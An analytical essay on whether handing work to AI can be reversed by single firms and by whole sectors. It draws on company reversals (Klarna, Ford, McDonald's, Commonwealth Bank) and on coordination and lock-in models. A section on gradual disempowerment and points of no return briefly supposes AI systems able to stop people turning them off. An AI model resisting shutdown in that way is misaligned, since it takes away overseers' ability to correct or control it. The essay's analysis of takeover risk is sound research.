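# Firm-level and society-wide reversibility of delegation to AI

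## What does it mean to reverse delegation to AI, and who would have to do it?

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system do work or make decisions that people previously handled. Reversing it means returning that work or those decisions to people, and delegation is reversible to the extent that people can do this. One organisation acting alone may be able to reverse delegation at modest cost even when its sector or society cannot, because organisations compete with and supply one another and hire from the same pool of skilled people.

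Suppose forty loan officers at a bank used to decide small-business loan applications, taking about a week on each. The bank then gave the decisions to an AI system, which answers in minutes, and laid off most of the officers. Some years later, the directors want to change the arrangement.

### Changing supplier, reversing alone and reversing together

The directors could cancel the contract with their AI supplier and buy a rival's system, but this would not be reversal, since a machine would still decide the loans. The bank would also face a switching cost, which is the cost of moving from one product or arrangement to another. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) applies to AI the older economics of switching costs, in which a supplier gains market power over customers who cannot leave cheaply, and suppliers tend to invest in winning such customers first and profit from them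 later. AI may reduce part of this cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which deals with digital platforms, separates the labour of migration, such as testing new connections between systems, from obstacles that cheap labour does not remove. One of those obstacles is that the other parties refuse to move, and the bank cannot pay all of them to agree.

The directors could instead return the decisions to staff. They would have to recruit or retrain loan officers, rewrite the lending rules for human readers and perhaps pay a penalty for ending the AI contract. These expenses are the firm-level switching cost, which is what one organisation pays to reverse while all others stay as they are. The definition excludes business lost after the change. If applicants have come to expect an answer the same morning, many will go to another bank, and the loss will continue for as long as the bank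 is slower than its competitors. That loss may be much larger than the switching cost. A combined figure would hide which of the two deters the bank from reversing.

If all banks return their lending to people, reversal becomes easier in one way and harder in another. A week's wait no longer drives applicants away, because no bank offers anything faster. But while a bank that reverses alone can hire forty officers from the rest of the industry or out of retirement, the banks cannot all do so in the same year. Skilled people, records, equipment and training places are reversal resources, the things that a return to human work uses up. A whole sector may need more of them than are available, even though one bank would use very little of the supply.

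More people would also have to act. Brokers may send applications in a format that only software reads, investors who buy the loans may expect a machine-made risk score, and supervisors may have written their rules around automatic logs. No board of directors has authority over all of them. Reversal at this scale therefore requires system-level reversal capacity, which is the ability of a sector or society to act together to return delegated work to people within a stated time and keep it there. A sector lacks this capacity over a five-year horizon if it would need twenty years to train its officers, or if it would return the work to people and then drift back to AI a year later.

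### Some terms from economics

A network effect exists when a product or practice is worth more to each user as more people use it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts an equation for technological lock-in by the economist Brian Arthur to express this for AI:

U(n) = P(n)/C + r·n

U is the value of using AI to one user when n people have adopted it, P is the rate at which the work succeeds, C is the cost of doing the work, and r is the benefit each additional adopter brings to the others. In this version, P falls as n rises because undetected errors spread and people lose the skill to judge results. Low cost and the r·n term can still keep AI attractive to each user while the results get worse for all of them.

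Complementarity is the broader idea that an organisation benefits more from a choice when more organisations make the same choice. Shared formats and compatible products are one source of it.

A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. If every bank uses AI to make lending decisions, and any bank that switched back to people on its own would lose money, then using AI is an equilibrium. Having people make the decisions could be a second equilibrium, for instance if brokers and supervisors accepted only loan files signed by a named officer.

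An externality is a cost or benefit of someone's choice that falls on others. A bank that stops training junior loan officers saves money, but other banks that would later have hired those officers bear part of the cost.

Hysteresis occurs when a change persists after its cause is reversed. If cheap AI replaced all loan officers and then became expensive again, lending might stay with AI because no loan officers would be left to do it.

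### The argument in premises

1. A single organisation can reverse cheaply while the others stay as they are. (Empirical.)
2. What reversal is worth to each organisation depends on how many of the others reverse. (Empirical, though theory shows how it can happen.)
3. The others have settled on AI-run standards, meaning speeds, formats, price levels or legal expectations that in practice only AI-run operations can meet. (Empirical.)
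4. Therefore cheap exit for one organisation does not show that exit is possible for all of them together. (An inference from the premises.)

The first premise will hold for only some organisations. A bank whose former loan officers still work in another department can reverse delegation more easily than one that closed its loan department ten years ago.

For the second, Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, supply a worked mechanism. They model a local economy of service firms that all have access to the same AI. Each firm either keeps a full human team to work with the AI or uses the AI to replace part of the team. Let x be the share of firms that keep their teams. The extra profit that one firm earns by keeping its own is

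G(x) = κM(x) − dℓw(x)

where M is the size of the local market, κ is the additional profit that a full team earns per unit of market size, dℓ is the number of workers whom automation would remove, and w is the wage. Workers spend part of their pay locally, so M grows with x. The wage grows with x as well, and this pulls the other way: once most firms have automated, workers are cheaper and a team costs less to rebuild. If the spending effect is the stronger of the two, keeping people pays better the more firms do it. G can then be negative when all the others have automated and positive when all the others have kept their teams. In that case both universal automation and universal human teams are equilibria, even if changing over costs a firm nothing.

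The firms with full teams go on using AI, so this is at most a model of partial reversal. Its results also differ across uses of AI. In a numerical illustration based on American professional services, Banerjee and Wang find that human teams are the only equilibrium when the AI works with low or medium autonomy. At high autonomy, both human teams and automation are possible, and above that level automation is the only equilibrium. In lending, the dependence could run the opposite way. A lone bank with human officers might profit from being rare, because it could attract the applicants whom every machine turns down.

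The third premise needs checking separately for each standard. Applicants may like an answer within minutes and still accept a week's wait without much complaint, but a contract that obliges the bank to answer within the hour would not allow that wait.

The conclusion is only that one bank's ability to reverse delegation does not prove that the whole sector could. It does not establish that collective exit is impossible. That would require showing either that no group of banks large enough to make reversal worthwhile for its members could form and stay together, or that the sector could not train enough officers in the time allowed. The training obstacle does not depend on premise 2, since banks cannot all hire the same forty people even if they are indifferent to one another's methods. Similarly, one bank's failed attempt does not prove that the sector is stuck, because a bank that cannot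 compete when it alone is slow may be able to if other banks slow down too.

### Where the concern comes from

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws an early form of the distinction, observing that people can deactivate individual AI systems but that AI development as a whole has no off-switch. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds an explanation of how dependence grows. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, others need more AI to keep up, people lose the skills to take command again, and switching the systems off becomes increasingly disruptive. The paper compares this to power grids, which a society can shut down only with immense disruption.

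Competition is central to "gradual disempowerment", an account that Jan Kulveit and five co-authors first published in January 2025. The conference version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. Replacing human labour and judgement with AI makes these systems less dependent on people and weakens deliberate controls such as voting and consumer choice. An organisation that keeps people in roles where AI is cheaper or better loses ground to those that do not, so each has reason to delegate whatever its leaders think of the overall result. People's loss of influence in one domain can then contribute to losses in another, because economic power shapes politics and culture. The paper concludes that the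 loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible" even if no AI system seizes power.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual accounts of AI risk add social domains to the more technical accounts without working them out in detail. This gap is serious for the question of reversal, because "effectively irreversible" could refer to lost skills, competition or a lack of political will, and each would call for a different remedy. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions the endpoint of these accounts, arguing that people could stay economically powerful after AI has taken over most work, because they would own the capital and could tax whatever AI systems earned. On this view, economic power would become concentrated among fewer people, but humanity as a whole would not lose it. This objection is strong against the claim that people would lose all influence,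 but much weaker against the claim that they would lose the ability to reverse delegation, since a bank's shareholders can collect all its profit and still be unable to find anyone who knows how to judge a loan.

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) examines how humanity could be permanently disempowered even if each AI system stops when told to. It defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of humanity's ability to exert any meaningful influence over the state and direction of civilisation. The routes to it include a shutdown that is too disruptive, a human veto that makes whoever keeps it uncompetitive, and coordination that is never good enough. In the lending example, these difficulties would remain even if every bank had a working off-switch. Switching off the AI might halt credit to small firms, a bank whose officers reviewed every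 decision would be slower than its rivals, and an agreement among all banks to restore review might never come about.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a similar definition but also requires the loss of realistic means of restoring human influence. It adds that delegation alone is not disempowerment, and that a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is permanently impossible. A claim about reversal capacity should therefore name its time limit, because "the banks can never do it" is almost impossible to test, while "the banks could not do it within five years" is testable.

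### Being unable and being unwilling

Gabriel Alfour's *AI Timelines and Points of No Return* distinguishes two thresholds. At the hard point of no return, AI systems can prevent people from turning them off. At the soft point of no return, people will not want to turn them off, for instance because the economy, the military or their romantic relationships depend on them. Alfour expects the soft point to come first and to be roughly as hard to recover from as the hard one. In a longer essay, Alfour instead defines the soft point as the stage at which people could in theory turn the systems off, but too little geopolitical will remains to do it. One reader objected that political will comes and goes, so its absence today cannot mark a point of no return. Alfour replied that the term refers to a state in which institutions have become so captive that no independent will to govern is left.

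AI may keep the work either because people want to take it back and cannot, or because they could take it back and prefer not to. The exchange centers on these two situations, which look alike from outside.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) includes a result titled "Irreversibility of Automation" which, despite its name, describes a standing preference for AI and not an obstacle to reversal. It assumes that switching costs are negligible and that human costs and organisational constraints stay fixed. Under those assumptions, once an AI system does a task at a lower risk-adjusted cost than a person, the cost-minimising allocation never goes back to that person. The task would go back if people became better at it, the AI became riskier or new regulation came in.

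Such a preference may be sound. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, points to research since Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction, which has shown that statistical methods can outperform human judgement in some domains. If AI judges loans more accurately than officers did, at lower cost, and everyone is better off, then staying with AI is not a trap, however difficult it would be to go back. But that last condition is hard to meet, because borrowers and shareholders may gain while former loan officers and applicants the system wrongly rejects lose. Better coordination among banks would not settle such a conflict of interests.

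One way to distinguish unwillingness from inability is to ask what the people concerned would choose if a joint return cost nothing and each could count on the others to take part. They are unwilling if they would still choose AI, and unable if they would choose to return but cannot bring that about or make it last. In the range where Banerjee and Wang find two equilibria, human teams are the better outcome for the local economy as a whole, so an economy that has settled on automation is unable to return rather than unwilling. Where automation is profitable for each firm whatever the others do, a joint return would unravel unless something kept it in place. The return might still be worthwhile, because each firm keeps its own saving on wages while most of the spending its former workers cut would have gone to other firms.

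Over time, people who are unable to reverse delegation can also become unwilling to. The result in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* holds the cost of human work fixed, but that cost rises as loan officers retire and nobody trains replacements. After ten years the directors may sincerely prefer AI because the human alternative has become poor and expensive, and a survey of their preferences would not show that they once had a better one. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", rather than whether people keep a nominal right to withdraw it. Being able to reverse delegation has some value even to people who are content with AI today, since the system's performance or their view of it may change. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend that organisations measure this ability.

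## How easily do single organisations take work back from AI?

The first premise, that one organisation can easily reverse while the others stay as they are, can be checked directly because companies have publicly reversed AI projects since 2024. Most did so after the AI performed worse than they had expected. Reversal was quick where the human staff were still in place and slow where experienced people had already left.

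### Four companies

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a "voice bot", an AI system that sorts incoming calls. It withdrew the cuts in August after a three-week review, as Crozier (2025) reported in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. The bank told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It apologised to the staff and let them keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payout. The Finance Sector Union, which represents the staff, gave a more specific explanation in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. It said the bank had claimed that the bot was reducing calls, while union members saw calls increase, managers offer overtime and team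 leaders answer phones. There was also a dispute before the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union has an interest in this account, but the bank's admission that it still needed all 45 people fits it well.

This reversal was easy because the 45 people, out of about 2,400 contact centre staff, still worked at the bank, so it only had to cancel a plan rather than rebuild a department. The reversal did not change the bank's general direction. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that the union counted more than 1,000 job cuts at the bank in 2026. The bank replied that over 500 of those people had moved to other roles, and it described the latest round as "structural and operational" change, so the total is not a count of jobs lost to AI.

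McDonald's handed over more of the work, but only in a trial. From 2021 it tested an IBM system that took spoken orders at the drive-throughs of more than 100 restaurants. In June 2024 it told franchisees that it would switch the system off by 26 July, according to FOX 29's *McDonald's ending AI drive-thru ordering*. Customers had often complained about misheard orders, but the company said it was ending the test because it wanted to explore voice ordering "more broadly". Crews at the test restaurants went back to taking orders, as crews in the rest of the chain had done throughout the trial.

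The return did not last. In 2024 a McDonald's executive quoted in Tasting Table's *McDonald's Is Removing Its Current AI Technology From More Than 100 Drive-Thrus* still expected voice ordering to be part of the restaurants' future. By June 2026 ArchIQ, a new system built with Google, had handled a million transactions at five test locations, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Fired Its AI. Now It’s Back With Google’s* (2026). In September the company decided to deploy ArchIQ across its network, with the American rollout to start in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026).

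Over the whole period, McDonald's replaced one AI supplier with another and had people take the orders in between. The two years from the shutdown to the new test therefore measure how long it took to switch suppliers rather than to return the work to people. McDonald's could also wait for a product it liked, whereas a company or government that had to remove its AI supplier at once, for example on security grounds, could not.

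Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the most cited case of an organisation taking work back from AI. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, that the result was "lower quality", and that customers would always be able to reach a person. Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that Klarna had taken on only two freelance agents under the new scheme. A spokesperson said that the company was still "AI-first" and still not replacing most employees who left.

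Klarna added a human option to its AI service but did not take back the work of 700 people. Its customer service had never been fully automatic. Several thousand people at outside call-centre companies were answering its customers throughout, according to heise's *After AI offensive*. Siemiatkowski wanted to replace these contractors with Klarna's own recruits, so part of the plan would move work from one group of people to another. In a later interview covered by the trade publication Customer Experience Dive, he said that the AI assistant was answering the easy questions and that Klarna had shrunk from 7,000 employees to 3,000, with fewer than 2,000 expected by 2030.

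Ford's case is larger and took longer. After relying too heavily on automated systems, the carmaker added about 350 veteran engineers over roughly three years to improve quality control. Charles Poon, a vice president, said in June 2026 that Ford had mistakenly thought introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. According to Quartz (2026), citing the BBC, many of the most experienced engineers had left before the company used what they knew.

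Accounts differ on where the 350 engineers came from. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes them as former Ford employees and people from Ford's suppliers. Ford said in a statement, reproduced in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, that it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent". Promoting an engineer doesn't bring back anyone whom AI had replaced, so Ford's statement doesn't support headlines about the company rehiring the victims of AI layoffs.

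Ford had strong reasons to act, since recalls were costing it $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. The engineers now run weekly design reviews, train junior staff and reprogram the AI tools. Ford has risen from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality by the research firm J.D. Power, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, speaks of savings of "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars" on warranties and recalls. Some of the improvement may be due to other changes, such as Ford putting engineering, manufacturing and quality under one executive in 2023. Ford returned some judgement to people but kept the AI and automated more of the checking. It has more than 1,000 cameras with AI vision software inspecting parts in 33 plants.

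These cases support a modest version of the first premise. A company can put people back alongside its AI within weeks if they never left, and within a few years if it has to gather experts from elsewhere. Going back seems to have been cheap, but this is mostly an inference from its small scale and, in Ford's case, from savings that probably exceeded the cost of 350 salaries. The bank in the lending example is in a harder position than any of the four, because it laid off most of its loan officers years ago and wants to return whole decisions to people.

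### How common reversals are

Nobody has a reliable count of how often organisations take work back from AI. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts ...*, calls the frequency hard to know, and most of the available figures come from companies that sell related products or services.

SHL, which sells tests for assessing job applicants and staff, published the most widely reported survey in October 2026. The research firm Propeller Insights surveyed 2,036 employed adults online for SHL, about half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom (SmarterArticles, *AI Rebounding*, 2026). *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), a second SmarterArticles blog post, reports that 19.1% of the American respondents had lost a job to AI and later been asked to return. The headline of Hong's *‘AI rebounding’* (2026) presents nearly the same figure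 as a share of workers whom AI had replaced, rather than of all American respondents.

The two readings imply very different totals. If a fifth of all employed Americans had gone through this, that would be tens of millions of people, but Bussewitz puts the number affected by AI-related job cuts in the tens of thousands. Either the smaller group is the right base or many respondents understood "replaced" very loosely. On Hong's reading, roughly four in five replaced workers had not been asked to come back. The sample also included only people with jobs, so it missed anyone AI had replaced who was still out of work.

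Forrester, a research firm that sells advice to businesses, reports that 55% of employers regret laying people off for AI and expects companies to quietly reverse half of such layoffs (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*). The first figure measures regret and the second is a forecast, so neither is a count of reversals. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) cites studies in which roughly a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had either rehired some or regretted the decision. That share covers both groups but is still lower than Forrester's figure for regret alone, which suggests that the surveys asked different questions or reached different kinds of employer. Hiring managers in finance, law, marketing and healthcare have also told Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns its money from such hiring, that they filled jobs like the ones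 they had cut.

The number of failed AI projects is a poor measure of how often companies take work back from AI, because a company can keep a disappointing system. IBM, which sells AI systems, surveyed 2,000 chief executives and found that only one AI project in four had delivered the promised return, and that companies had extended only 16% of projects across the whole organisation. In the same survey, which Ivanova describes, 64% of the executives said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they understood the technologies' value. Executives with that worry may keep a poor AI system because rivals have one, in which case low returns would lead to few reversals.

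The surveys also offer some evidence on the terms of rehiring. Among the people in SHL's survey whom employers had asked to return, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted written guarantees of job security and 8% would not return on any terms. Forrester expects employers to refill the jobs abroad or at much lower pay. These findings could both be right, because SHL recorded workers' demands and Forrester predicted what employers would offer. The terms depend largely on how many other employers are looking for the same people.

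### The conditions these companies relied on

All four companies took work back from AI while other companies still employed people to do such work. When Klarna cut its use of outsourced agents, the call-centre companies moved them to other clients, and according to Siemiatkowski nobody lost their job. Those clients then paid for the work that kept the agents in practice. If those clients had installed similar chatbots in the same year, the agents would have had little work to move to, and Klarna might have found fewer trained people when it wanted them again. According to Rogelberg, Ford recruited partly from its own suppliers. This solved Ford's problem by moving expertise from one part of the car industry to another, which could not have worked for every carmaker and supplier at once.

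Customers also still accepted human service. People who ring a bank or order at a drive-through are used to dealing with a person, and none of the four companies had to meet a standard that only AI could reach. At Klarna, human agents were even a selling point. Siemiatkowski describes human contact as a future "VIP experience" and compares it to handmade furniture, which people came to value more once factories made cheap furniture. If he is right, Klarna benefits because human service is rare, as a lone bank with human loan officers might, and its success would not show that the rest of the industry could do the same.

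The periods of delegation were short. The Commonwealth Bank withdrew its cuts within weeks of announcing them, and Klarna changed course about fifteen months after its announcement about 700 agents. McDonald's ran its trial for three years, but only in a small part of the chain. Ford was the only one of the four companies where lost expertise was already part of the problem, and the only one that needed years to recover. A single case cannot establish how recovery time grows with the length of delegation, and measurements of skill loss are better evidence for that.

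In at least three of the four cases, the company found that AI did the job less well than it had hoped. Returning the work to people was therefore in its commercial interest, and it had little to fear from competitors who kept a worse system. The concern about irreversible delegation is mainly about cases where the AI performs well but people want the work back for another reason, such as directors no longer being able to judge whether its decisions are sound. A company that takes work back in those cases gives up an advantage that its competitors keep. The McDonald's case also suggests that poor performance can quickly stop being a reason to reverse, since two years after dropping one system the company was testing a better one. Reversals from 2024 to 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to how companies will behave with more capable AI.

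Public reports are also a distorted sample, because they can miss both successful and failed reversals. Lucy Beaumont, a senior vice president at SHL, told Bussewitz that companies do not always announce reversals, partly because shareholders may have welcomed the original cuts. Successful reversals may be more common than the news suggests. But failed attempts are probably even harder to see. A company that advertised for its former specialists, found none and kept its AI would have nothing to announce, and from outside it would look like a company that was satisfied with its AI. Surveys of rehired workers would miss it too, because it rehired nobody. To estimate how often reversal fails, researchers would have to start with all the companies that had delegated a particular task, ask which had tried to take it back, and count those that could not.

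## Why can a group be stuck when every member could leave cheaply?

A group may stay with AI for three reasons even though each member could leave cheaply. Each firm may be waiting for the others to leave, each may profit from AI at the others' expense, or all of them may need the same few specialists. A remedy for one problem can be useless against another. Invented figures for 100 lending firms, each too small to change conditions for the rest by itself, illustrate this.

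### Coordination

AI runs a share x of the firms and people run the others. An AI-run firm earns 6 + 4x a year, and a human-run firm earns 12 − 6x. As x grows, brokers and investors adopt formats that suit AI-run firms, so those firms earn more and human-run firms earn less.

Each of the 100 firms earns 12 if people run every firm and 10 if AI runs every firm. But if one firm alone switched back from AI to people, its earnings would fall from 10 to 6, even if hiring staff and leaving the AI contract cost it nothing. Each arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no firm gains by switching alone, so a group that has settled on the worse one can stay there.

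A firm earns more with human work than with AI when 12 − 6x is greater than 6 + 4x, which happens when x, the share of firms run by AI, is below 0.6. At least 41 of the 100 firms must therefore return to human work together. A group of this size is the critical coalition, the smallest group whose joint reversal makes staying reversed worthwhile for each member. With 41 firms back, each of them earns 8.46 and an AI-run firm earns 8.36.

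Now suppose that returning also has a cost, such as a lease on offices and filing systems at s a year for as long as the firm works with people. Returning then pays only if the share of firms still delegating to AI, x, is below (6 − s)/10. If s is 1, more than 50 firms have to return together. If a government paid the whole lease, s would be 0 and every obstacle visible in a single firm's accounts would be gone, but more than 40 firms would still have to return together, and a firm returning alone would still lose 4 a year.

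A coalition of firms that returns to human work may be able to hold together and still be worse off than before. The 41 firms earn 8.46 each, compared with 10 when AI ran everything. They are counting on the other 59 to follow, and those firms have reason to, since human work now pays better for them too. If some firms cannot follow, at least 67 must return before the returning firms earn more than they did under AI, and more than 80 must return before the 100 firms' combined earnings are higher than they were under AI.

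A temporary subsidy could have led the group into this position. When people run every firm, the first to adopt AI would earn 6 instead of 12, so it would need a subsidy of more than 6 a year. The subsidy needed, 6 − 10x, shrinks as more firms adopt and reaches zero at 60 firms. Just beyond that point, the subsidy can end and the remaining firms will still adopt AI. This is a case of hysteresis, because ending the subsidy does not bring people back.

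The subsidy could come from the AI supplier instead of a government. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) describes penetration pricing, in which a supplier sells cheaply to early customers so that later ones will follow. Once AI ran all 100 lenders, the supplier could raise its annual price by almost 4 before any lender would gain by leaving alone. Each lender would then earn little more than 6, half of what it earned before AI. But a higher price also makes it easier for lenders to leave together. After an increase of 3, the critical coalition would shrink from 41 firms to 11, and the members of any group of 17 or more that left together would each earn more than the 7 they had been earning with AI. A supplier that feared such a joint departure would therefore have reason to charge less.

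### Externality

Suppose instead that an AI-run firm earns 14 − 6x, while a human-run firm earns 12 − 6x as before. Each firm that adopts AI now harms all the others, whether AI or people run them. An adopter might stop training junior staff or, as in the AI Layoff Trap model, lay off people whose spending supported other firms. A firm earns 2 more with AI than with people, however many others use it. Yet each firm earns 8 if AI runs them all and 12 if people do.

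| Share of firms run by AI | Human-run firm, both examples | AI-run firm, coordination | AI-run firm, externality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.4 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| 0.6 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

A firm that returns alone ends up with a profit of 6 in both examples, so we cannot tell from its failure which problem the group has. A joint return would distinguish a coordination problem from an externality. If the problem is coordination, 41 firms that have returned have no reason to go back to AI. With an externality, even a return by all 100 would not last, because each firm could then raise its profit from 12 to about 14 by adopting AI again.

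A penalty on AI-run firms could sustain the return in either case. In the externality case, a penalty of just over 2 a year is enough at every stage, but it must be permanent. In the coordination case, the penalty must exceed 4 to get the first firm to return. The amount needed then falls as other firms return, and the penalty can end once more than 40 have returned.

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) worked out the general theory of such either-or choices. The externality example is what Schelling calls a multiperson prisoner's dilemma. Everyone has the same best choice whatever the others do, yet everyone is better off the more the others refrain from it. Schelling defines k as the smallest number of people who, by refraining together, end up better off than if nobody had refrained. Among the 100 lenders, k is 34. If 34 firms are run by humans, each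 of those 34 earns 8.04, compared with 8 when AI ran all 100, while each of the other 66 earns 10.04.

These 34 firms benefit from their agreement, but each would benefit more by breaking it than by staying reversed, so they are not a critical coalition in the sense used for the coordination example. A contract with a large enough fine could keep them together, but whether it would be worth signing depends on who is outside it. In Schelling's example of a whaling ration, restraint by any number of ships is pointless if enough others hunt without limit. A pact among domestic lenders could fail in the same way if AI-run lenders from abroad could enter the market freely.

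Schelling's title comes from professional ice hockey, where players in 1969 went without helmets although many thought this foolish. According to a *Newsweek* report that Schelling quotes, some feared ridicule and others believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage in play. Ridicule would stop once everyone wore a helmet, so a rule lasting a few seasons might be enough. If helmets did slow players down, each player would still gain by taking his off, so the rule would have to stay. One player said that if the league required helmets, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind", but he could have said this whichever reason mattered more.

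### Scarce reversal resources

The group can also be stuck when no firm's profit depends on what the others choose. Suppose 100 lenders all want to return, and each needs 10 experienced loan officers. Only 100 such officers are available, and training produces another 100 a year. Any ten firms can return now, but all 100 need 1,000 officers, which would take nine more years of training. Each firm could truthfully report that it could return at once, but it would be wrong to conclude from these reports that all 100 could do so together.

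More training places would shorten the wait, but an agreement or a penalty on AI would not. Doubling the intake to 200 a year would cut the wait to five years if someone could teach the additional trainees. The teachers would probably have to come from the same 100 officers, in which case fewer than ten firms could return at the start.

The nine-year estimate also assumes that no officer leaves the profession. If 5% left each year, it would take 13 years to reach 1,000. If 10% left each year, the number would approach 1,000 but never reach it, because departures would rise until they nearly equalled the 100 new officers joining each year.

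A shortage of staff makes a coordination problem worse. In the coordination example, the critical coalition of 41 firms needs 410 officers, and there will not be that many for four years. If ten firms return to human management each year as officers become available, the first to return lose money until enough others have joined them. A human-run firm earns 3 less than an AI-run one in the first year, 2 less in the second and 1 less in the third. A fund that made up the difference would pay out 100 in total, a tenth of what the 100 firms earn in one year when AI runs them all. But the firms would have to trust that the fund would last and that later firms would return too.

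### How a small lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) presents the best-known theory of how a group ends up with one technology. Firms arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses permanently between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more attractive with every firm that adopts it.

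The numbers of adopters determine when preferences stop mattering. As *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* sets out, firms that prefer B start choosing A when

n(A) − n(B) > p/g

where n(A) and n(B) are the numbers that have adopted each technology, p is how much those firms prefer B, and g is the benefit that each earlier adoption adds. Suppose that p/g is 5, and that the same figure applies to firms that prefer A. Before either technology is six adoptions ahead, the lead rises and falls like a gambler's winnings on fair coin tosses. Once one is six ahead, every later firm chooses it. This takes 36 arrivals on average, and the technology that is three ahead at any moment has a three in four chance of winning.

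The winner may be the worse technology. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, suggests the petrol car as an example. With equal development, steam might have suited cars as well as petrol or better, but petrol engines were briefly ahead in the late 1890s, manufacturers switched to them, and steam never caught up. Economists dispute how often such lock-in occurs.

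Subsidies are difficult to use in this model because, after lock-in, a small subsidy to the excluded technology changes nobody's choice and a large one drives out the technology that had been dominant. If a government wants to keep both people and AI in a kind of work that both do well, a subsidy may fail to achieve that. Arthur also finds that both technologies can survive if the benefits of further adoption run out before the gap between them grows too wide, because firms then go on following their own preferences. Human-run lenders could then keep a share of the market even if AI had most of it.

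Firms in Arthur's model never reconsider their choice, so the model explains how a group comes to use one technology but not whether the group could give it up. It also assumes that a firm benefits only from those who adopted before it. A lender considering going back from AI to people would care at least as much about how many others would follow as about how many had already gone back.

### Why a group may stay put even when all would gain

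Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner (1985) showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* that firms will not remain with an inferior standard if they can see one another's moves, know one another's preferences, and all prefer the alternative. Suppose the 100 lenders in the coordination example decide in turn, publicly and irrevocably. If the first 99 have returned to people, the last will too, because it earns 12 with people and 6 with AI. The 99th can foresee this and returns as well. The same reasoning leads back to the first lender, which returns because it knows that all the others will follow.

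Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of this field, find the argument fairly convincing for two groups but much less convincing for many. With 100 lenders, it requires a chain of about 100 inferences, each of which assumes that everyone further along is rational, and people do not reason reliably over such chains. The first lender to leave AI earns 12 if all the others follow at once and 6 if none do, while staying earns it 10, so it has to be more than two-thirds sure of being followed. The argument fails if lenders doubt that the others trust it.

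Incomplete information is a problem even for two firms. Suppose two banks use AI, and neither knows whether the other wants to return to using people. A keen bank would return even if it were alone. A willing bank gains 2 if both return and loses 4 if it returns alone. An opposed bank will never return. Each bank thinks the other has a 20% chance of being keen, a 50% chance of being willing and a 30% chance of being opposed. A bank that waits can still follow the other later.

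A willing bank gains nothing by going first if the other is keen, since a keen bank will move anyway. Going first gains it 2 if the other is willing (probability 0.5) and loses it 4 if the other is opposed (probability 0.3). The average gain is 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2, so it waits. Both banks are willing one time in four, and then both wait and neither returns, although both would have gained from returning. If each had known what the other wanted, one would have gone first and the other would have followed. Farrell and Saloner call this failure excess inertia.

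Asking each other would help these two banks, but Farrell and Klemperer note that talk need not solve the problem when preferences are private. A bank that mildly prefers AI might follow a rival that had already returned, but by pretending to be firmly opposed to returning, it could discourage the rival from returning at all. Firms may also be afraid to talk. American radio stations adopted AM stereo slowly in part because they avoided open coordination for fear of competition law, and the regulator did not choose among the rival systems for them.

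Timing can prevent a joint return to human operation even when everyone is known to want it. Farrell and Klemperer describe a model by Ostrovsky and Schwarz in which each party chooses a target date but may miss it slightly. Suppose two banks each earn 10 a year while both use AI and 12 once both have returned to human operation. If only one has returned, it earns 3 and the other earns 6. Waiting slightly longer saves a bank money at a rate of 7 a year if it would have returned first, but costs it 6 a year if it would have returned second. At least one bank has an even or better chance of being first, so it prefers to wait slightly longer. The other then has reason to do the same, so no pair of dates is stable. If a bank that returned alone earned 6 instead of 3, waiting would save it only 4 a year, and an agreed date could hold. Whether a plan for joint return survives may therefore depend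 on small differences in how much the first bank to return loses.

A large firm can help in all these situations because its move changes the other firms' incentives, as Farrell and Klemperer point out. If one company owned 41 of the 100 lenders in the coordination example, having those 41 return would alone make returning the better choice for the rest.

### Individual and collective switching costs

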